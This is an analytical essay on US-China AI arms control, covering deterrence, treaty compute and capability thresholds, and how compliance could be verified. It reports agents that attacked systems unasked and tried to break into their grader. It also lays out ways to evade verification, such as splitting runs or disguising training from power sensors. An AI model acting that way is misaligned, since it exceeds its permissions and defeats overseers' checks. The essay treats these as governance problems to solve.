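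Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such sabotage is feasible because data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground and most AI companies have poor security. Their clearest red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Such research could give one country a sudden lead or leave nobody in control.

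Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a country would lose its program whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined rival toward less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on defense. Their reply supports only the claim that the threat would cause delay, which is weaker than the proposal's original claim.

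The saboteur also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal acknowledges. A mistaken report could lead one country to attack a harmless project. A report could also come too late to be useful. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. But Forethought, using the AI Futures Project's own estimates, calculates that Plan A's growth in computing would make the process about 25 times faster by 2033 and 600 times faster by 2040, so that a year's progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

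Good security would also undermine the threat of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that as projects improve their defenses, missile strikes could become the only threat left, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation." This is probably the most serious objection, because both governments have good reasons to want better security anyway.

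In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and the researcher Oscar Delaney dispute the parallel with nuclear deterrence. They argue that a victim of sabotage might not know who had attacked it and that retaliation would be less reliable than in the nuclear case. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on stopping a project early, not on retaliating, so it can work even if nobody identifies the attacker.

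That answer does not cover Plan A, which relies on open threats of destruction. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If either country cheated, the other would destroy its data centers. Forethought doubts that a government would carry this out. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the punishment, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centers could expect to lose its own. The plan also exposes chip factories and robots to attack, so enforcing it could mean destroying most of both economies, and a president who hesitated for a few days might act too late.

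Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They are right that countries may try to sabotage each other anyway. They also recommend negotiated red lines and verification to make deterrence more stable. With those added, MAIM becomes a way to enforce an agreement, which is more convincing than using it as a substitute for one.

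Others propose reducing the fear of coming second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also use resilience to deter conflict, without disrupting American progress. If each country could protect its networks, economy and nuclear forces against a more advanced rival, that rival would gain less from a breakout.

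Suppose that, in the simple game, resilience cut the value of advancing alone from 10 to 7 and raised the value of being left behind from 2 to 4. Each country would then choose restraint whatever the other did once q passed 2 percent, instead of 20 percent. Either country could start building such defenses without the other's permission, although nobody knows whether they would hold against a superintelligence.

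## Writing a binding limit: what is capped and at what level

Even if Washington and Beijing decided that restraint was worth its drawbacks, they would still have to agree on what to restrain. A promise not to build "dangerous" AI would let each government declare its own models safe, so a binding agreement needs a threshold, a measurable level above which the rule applies. The threshold determines which laboratories have to stop, what ordinary users lose and how quickly the rule goes out of date.

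### A treaty in draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if built soon. They describe the treaty's numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

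The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10^24 operations | Nobody may train a new model with more |
| Strict post-training threshold | 10^23 operations | Nobody may retrain an existing model with more |
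| Monitored threshold | 10^22 operations | Larger runs need approval and monitoring |
| Chip cluster | 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | Larger clusters must sit in declared, monitored sites |

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

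The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in a week if run efficiently, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore easily train a small model, but would need far longer to train a forbidden one. Governments would have 120 days to bring larger clusters into declared sites. Big data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of the smaller of these clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely.

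People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of these were open-weight, so no treaty could recall them.

Models can improve without more computing, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover general training methods that would greatly raise capability or reduce the computing required, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted unless it made AI more capable in general. Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of the people involved, since they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers.

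An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty and act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would maintain the thresholds, and either country could veto that body's decisions. The technical body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

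Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they sketch one way it might grow. They think governments could already take some steps, such as setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and the incident channel agreed in September is a start. In the first stage, the two leaders would jointly rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two countries would build up transparency measures, gradually bring in other states, and end with the full treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly recommends that the two governments use their current dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

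### Capping training compute

A cap on training compute applies to every large run before it begins, whatever the developer intends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends the cap on those grounds, while admitting that compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

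Proposed caps on AI training runs vary by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements, only four of which specify how large a training run must be to be banned. One would ban runs above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27.

Such caps miss several ways of making a model more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three: letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, distilling a stronger model, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. The draft treaty covers fine-tuning, but its limit is 10^23 operations, so developers could still do typical fine-tuning on a model trained with 10^25 operations.

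Determining whether a developer has exceeded a compute cap mostly means counting operations. Developers would declare their runs, and inspectors would check the declarations. The two governments could still disagree about how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, so the draft uses the higher of two counts. Such a dispute is much easier to settle than one about whether a model is dangerous.

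### Capping measured capability

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, however little computing went into it. Some developers already use such thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind of test in which novices simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model improves the success rate.

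A test like this can catch an efficient model that a compute cap would miss, but it will miss abilities that the testers fail to draw out. Because it needs a trained model, it may also come too late if the danger is a model that escapes its developer's control. Testing partly trained versions would help, and the draft treaty lets its technical body demand those versions and order a pause.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing the limit on a simpler measure, pretraining loss or perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text in pretraining, the first stage of training, so a lower number means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient. *OpenAI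 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers this measure to compute for that reason.

Its weakness is that much recent progress comes from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the cap would at best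 halve the speed of progress.

A limit on loss might be less effective because developers would change their methods to suit it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, one is that laboratories would push harder on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinitely bad, so it would comply with the limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might not notice a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable outside party judges compliance. They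 hope later rules would cover what it misses.

A treaty could also set its threshold at the point where AI does most of the work of building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers one way to measure this, estimating that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This measure is more closely related to the danger than a count of operations is, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

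Someone outside the company would have to confirm such a figure, and a recent attempt shows how hard that is. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a high level of access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese government that saw only the published version would have to take the conclusion on trust, as would Washington if the laboratory were in Shanghai.

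### Red lines

A red line forbids a use or behavior outright. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on September 22, 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The organizers kept the risk of extinction out of their central message because they expected it to drive away many signatories, and warned instead about losing meaningful human control. By early December, governments had not reached the agreement the Call asked for.

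Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on their five red lines in Beijing eighteen months before the Call. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes enforcing them through domestic regulation and international collaboration.

Red lines are easy to explain, and they apply to models of every size. They suit uses that a government can forbid in advance, such as designing a biological weapon or giving AI the authority to launch a nuclear one. They work less well for behavior that nobody intends. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program grading it. If a treaty had already banned unauthorized cyberattacks by AI, the agents would have broken the ban before anyone could enforce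 it. Beijing might then have demanded that OpenAI stop training new models, while Washington might have called the attack an accident and offered a report.

A useful red line would therefore have to name the body that decides whether someone has crossed it and the consequence of crossing it. It could also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show before training or release that a model was very unlikely to cross the line. To show this, developers would need the same capability tests, which would have the same uncertainties.

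Training compute is the best main threshold for a pact meant to prevent loss of control because two governments that distrust each other can count it in advance, although a compute cap becomes less effective every year. Capability tests should back up the cap, and red lines should cover specific uses.

### How a compute cap wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models across years. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than earlier estimates. Scher and colleagues assumed threefold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold.

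The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train and gives the number that an equally capable model would need later.

| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that initially took 10^26 operations to train would fit under the draft's cap of 10^24 after about two years and seven months. After three years, sixteen unmonitored H100s could train it in about eleven months.

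These are extrapolations, and the highest rate is unlikely to last for three years. Improvements found on large models may not carry over fully to small ones. But progress can also come in large jumps, which could undermine a cap with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

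According to Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A ban at 10^27, the level in two of the four proposals, would have left those models at least a factor of ten below the limit. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues that this is also a problem for Plan A, which would publish algorithms on the assumption that only monitored clusters are large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that Kaplan wrote "most," so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

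Despite his figures, Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, as well as for the final training run. A cap on single runs does not restrict most of those experiments.

### Four repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. This would restrict users less than it seems to, because a hospital training its own diagnostic model would also need fewer operations for the same result. Monitoring would be the larger burden, because the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to one in about nineteen months. Inspectors would then have to ask about single machines in universities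 and small companies, and eventually about home computers. *The Closing Window* concludes that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The draft treaty would also make it hard to lower the cap in time. Its Council acts only by consensus, so a single government's objection would keep the old number in place, and the cap would weaker by default. It would be better for the treaty to lower the cap automatically every six months unless both governments agreed to stop. The right rate of decline is uncertain and may be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The technical body could adjust the schedule by testing models trained just under the cap, which the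 draft already allows.

Another repair is to add a capability trigger, which would stop or slow development once a model passed an agreed test. Ordinary users would lose almost nothing until then, so this repair would be the least burdensome at first. Small developers would still have to pay for tests that now mostly concern the largest companies. Once the trigger took effect, laboratories could also keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods could leak or be stolen, or could produce a sudden jump in capability if a company broke the rule or governments relaxed it.

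Governments could instead limit total computing power. The draft lets its Council restrict yearly chip production to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. This would slow research as well as training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to develop and test new algorithms. But the same chips also run models for customers, so people who never train a model would face higher prices or longer waits.

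A narrower version would limit only the computing that companies spend on improving their models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a definition that exempts some safety research and product development. In doubtful cases, they would err toward counting work as capability work, even if some of it is harmless, because companies will relabel whatever they can. Customers could keep their current services, but some improvements to those services would count against the limit. If the agreement collapsed, a company could quickly switch its chips back to research.

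Limits on research address the cause of the erosion and leave existing services running. AI would get cheaper more slowly for users, since the draft forbids more efficient chips as well as more efficient training. The limits would also apply well beyond the frontier laboratories. A university would have to wait for the technical body to add a new technique to its list before trying it in a run of more than 10^22 operations, which would take sixteen H100s about a week. The limits would be hardest to enforce against small teams that need little equipment.

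Any cap meant to last more than two or three years needs some limit on research, because lowering the cap alone would eventually require governments to monitor ordinary computers. A short pause could work without limiting research, but there would be a burst of progress when it ended.

### Acting before a crisis

Scher and colleagues want the limit in place before anyone has built a dangerous model, partly because waiting lets chips spread to more places and gives governments time to build secret data centers. Since nobody can say in advance how much training would produce a dangerous model, they prefer a cap that is too low to one that is too high.

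Their strongest argument is that a treaty only has to stop new training until a dangerous model exists, but afterward it also has to control how people run that model, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research. Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 suggests that this assumption held for about a year. A treaty written now would probably need rules for running the best existing models, which the draft mostly omits.

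This also counts against the paper's staged path. The 1991 START nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Even if negotiators agreed on a cap of 10^24 operations in only two years, at the sixfold yearly rate the cap would by then permit a model that now takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

There is some precedent for banning a technology in advance. Scher and colleagues cite the international protocol that forbids laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. But few companies or armies depended on blinding lasers, while governments expect AI to bring wealth and military power.

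Acting too early can also waste the time gained. Amodei makes a good argument that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for such research and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, so his argument supports a pause now.

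*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) nevertheless calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits instead. It gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes developers can make it safe. The first reason is strong against an American pause but much weaker against a verified agreement that also stops China. The other two apply to any halt, and their strength depends on how likely catastrophe is and how long the halt lasts.

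Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify this, and they want a halt that could last for decades. A short halt is easier to defend, because losing a few years of progress is a small sacrifice if the risk is anywhere near that high. For a halt of several decades, people would also have to weigh the diseases that AI might have cured, a loss that Scher and colleagues do not estimate.

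Another objection is that whoever proposes a limit may have selfish motives. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development collectively. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed days earlier for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. Chinese readers can easily conclude from the timing that a leading company wants to protect its lead, although the timing doesn't show whether a pause is a good idea.

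Anthropic asked for "the option" to slow down, as Quartz (2026) reported, and creating that option may be the most practical form of early action. The two governments could settle definitions, agree on how to count operations and draft the text now, then bring it into force when their leaders were ready. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a related request, asking Washington to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. Preparation would shorten the delay between a decision and a working limit, but the numbers in the text would need updating every few months. If leaders waited for an unmistakable warning, it might also come from a model already too capable for a cap on training to help.

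## Checking that the other side complies

If the two governments agreed on a cap, each would need a way to tell whether the other was obeying it. Inspectors would have to check the data centers that a country had declared and search for any that it had not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a country that wants to cheat will use whichever kind of site inspectors watch less closely. Strict monitoring of declared sites therefore achieves little if a hidden site is easy to run.

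| Method | What it can reveal | How a cheat could evade it | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | New chips that never reach a declared site | Front companies, smuggling | Company records exist; no international register |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centers | Smaller or scattered sites | In use |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Dummy equipment | Used in other treaties |
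| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Tampering, older chips without meters | Design |
| Power sensors on chips | Training disguised as other work | Disguises, corrupted test recordings | Laboratory prototype |
| Taps on network cables | Unexplained data leaving a site | Hidden links, portable drives | Design |
| Recomputing samples of a training run | False records | Data invented to pass the check | Research stage |
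| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and projects | Small, loyal teams | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Strict secrecy | In use |

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

How easily a country could hide a training run depends on how many chips the run uses. An Nvidia H100, the usual unit for such estimates, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed. Over 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21. The power figures below assume one kilowatt per chip, as *How to Catch a GPU* does.

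| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | 7,900 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts | 790 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.29 megawatts | 79 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.03 megawatts | 8 |

The draft treaty's figures imply chips that work about 2.5 times as fast, which is possible with less precise arithmetic. At that speed, every chip count in the table would be 60 percent lower.

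Satellites can find the largest data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers that look out of place beside a fairly small building. In one test cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because a load of 0.1 megawatts is ordinary for millions of commercial customers. Even a 10-megawatt load could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

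A run of 10^26 operations completed in 100 days would therefore need a site about three times the size that satellites can reliably detect. But a government could spread the work over a year and use a site just below that size. Satellites can help enforce a high cap against a country that wants to finish quickly, but they are almost useless for the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, because a run that small would need a far smaller site. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government were hiding its work, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

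A developer could also divide the run among several places. About 18 sites with 16 H100s each could complete 10^24 operations in 100 days, and each would be small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty. Chips in different buildings exchange data slowly, but researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that software that detects training from cloud companies' records becomes less accurate when a customer splits the job among several companies. Eighteen sites would be much easier to hide than the roughly 1,800 needed for a run of 10^26 operations. Someone would probably notice that many sites, since each would need its own equipment and network link.

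The simplest evasion may be to improve an existing model. A laboratory could download an open-weight model and retrain it. With 29 chips, which would cost about $900,000 at 2025 prices, it would reach the draft treaty's retraining limit in 100 days. Much of this retraining would probably be reinforcement learning, which looks much like serving customers from outside because the model spends most of its time attempting tasks. Inspectors might learn of it only from an informant, or from a released model that was better than it should have been.

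### Counting chips from factory to data center

Small sites are hard to find, so the best protection is to know where every chip went when it left the factory. This is feasible for new chips because their supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could record each chip and follow it through packaging and testing to a declared data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too.

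Existing chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but that the large data centers it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. With more work, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If they performed like H100s, a million chips could carry out 34 runs of 10^26 operations at once. Even if inspectors found 98.5 percent of all chips, as Plan A assumes, the remaining 300,000 could carry out ten.

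Smuggling has already made American records unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. A training run of 10^26 operations would need only 4 percent of those chips. Customs data also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

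Beijing may know where many of these chips are, and under an agreement it could order their owners to declare them. But Washington would have no independent list to check their declarations against.

Recent American cases show how a count of chips can go wrong. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. They allegedly diverted Nvidia servers to China and passed audits using faked documents and dummy equipment, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners, so a buyer's address doesn't reliably show who controls the chips. Treaty inspectors would have to switch on a sample of the declared chips, match them to a register, and return unannounced.

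### Inside a declared data center

On-site inspection has plenty of precedent. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, although none has ever done so. In a data center, inspectors could count chips, trace cables and install cameras. But they couldn't tell by looking whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

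A meter inside each chip would be the most direct way to check compliance. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an operator who controls the chip's basic software could probably falsify the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more secure design, in which thousands of tiny circuits on each chip count down a licensed allowance of computation and block the chip when the allowance runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of the chip, but nobody has built a working version. By one estimate, meters of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to check compliance, so a program that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

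Inspectors could attach a power sensor to a chip's supply cable much sooner. During training, a chip's power draw dips each time it pauses its main work to update the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200. Their software sorted the traces into training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

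They then disguised training in four ways. The software caught each of three disguises at least 99 percent of the time without having seen that one before. The fourth mixed small updates to a few parameters with ordinary use, and the software caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator using the slowest one would need about three times as many chips to finish on schedule.

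Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work only and had a detector flag anything that looked different. This avoids having to guess how an operator might cheat. On one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It failed when the recording of permitted work was contaminated. About 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording was enough to hide one kind of cheating completely, and no alarm revealed the contamination. Inspectors would therefore need some way other than the sensor to be certain what a chip was doing while they made the recording.

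False alarms could also be a problem in a full data center. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when thousands of chips trigger alarms together, but they might then miss a run that used only 290 chips.

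Sensors can show that a chip was training, but not whether the whole run stayed under the cap. To let inspectors check that, the developer would keep its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick intervals at random, recompute them on machines that both countries trusted, and compare the results with the saved copies. They would also check that the declared work added up to the total computing implied by the sensor readings, in case the developer had left a run out of its records.

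Random sampling works well even in a huge data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If an operator disguised a 290-chip run as other work in a 100,000-chip data center, about 0.3 percent of the records would be false, and 1,000 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

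The comparison is less dependable than the sampling. Repeating an AI computation often gives slightly different numbers, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a developer might hide something within them. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could invent code and data designed to pass the check. They say researchers still have to develop tests that detect this, as well as the trusted machines themselves.

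### Informants and spies

People who build or run an undeclared site can reveal it, while equipment at declared sites cannot. Scher suggests asylum for an informant's family and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can already interview staff.

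Neither method needs new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A site with 29,000 chips needs builders, electricians and operators, while a dozen trusted people might manage a site with 290. An engineer in either country who exposed a secret state program would risk prison.

Intelligence agencies would look for the rest by recruiting spies, intercepting messages and watching for unusual hiring or chip rentals. They already do this and need no one's permission. Nuclear treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 protected some of this work by forbidding either side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. But a government that accused its rival of running a secret site might be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the spy who reported it,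 and the rival could deny everything.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, from features in chips to spying, as largely independent. Three independent checks that each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation would together have a 66 percent chance, about twice the chance needed to deter a breakout in Gan's model. But the checks are less independent when a project is small. A site too small for satellites to notice also employs few people who could reveal it, so several checks would tend to fail together.

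### Checking limits on research

The draft treaty's restrictions on research would need checking too. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for this, without deciding which research governments should ban.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared AI organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
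| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Better security for models and algorithms |

The mechanisms cover secret state programs, established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and academics or small groups working on their own. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers involved. The number could be a few thousand or tens of millions, depending on whom the rules cover.

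For declared companies, Scher favors automated methods. An AI system would read a company's code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so that foreign inspectors would not have to see the rest. Inspectors would need some way to confirm that the system had received all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review.

Reviewing the code for large training runs may be more useful, because it could also expose work done elsewhere. Someone who found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would eventually want to use it in a large data center. If inspectors monitored all large data centers, they could spot the undeclared training method.

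Small experiments are the main gap in verification. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft treaty allows twice that many chips without monitoring, so a researcher could break the ban using only legal equipment. Some important ideas show their full value only at a larger scale, so later work on them would be easier to detect.

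A ban would also discourage people from attempting prohibited research. Scher guesses that research effort might fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level if breaking the rules could mean prison, but calls the figure speculative. This effect would weaken as AI took over the work, because the threat of prison would not deter AI systems and a project that relied on them would need fewer people who might report it.

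Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. Whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin soon, but most ways of checking what chips are doing need more development. The evidence supports fair confidence that inspectors could stop forbidden research at large, known laboratories that cooperated, but very little that they could rule out a small secret project.

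### What inspection gives away

A country that intends to comply with an agreement may still refuse inspection, because inspectors could learn things that help its rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two rival states. In the model, an agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough that cheating would probably be detected, but reveals so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than use what it had learned to attack or out-arm the other. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

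Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made the world suspect that the programs continued. By contrast, the great powers managed to limit battleships between the world wars without admitting inspectors, because spies could count ships under construction.

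The dilemma is worse when inspections could also expose other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that its severity depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely both sectors use it. Civilian nuclear plants can hide weapons work, but they have little to do with the rest of a country's armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else. AI looks much the same in military and civilian use and will probably spread through both. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggest that governments limit harmful behavior instead of capability.

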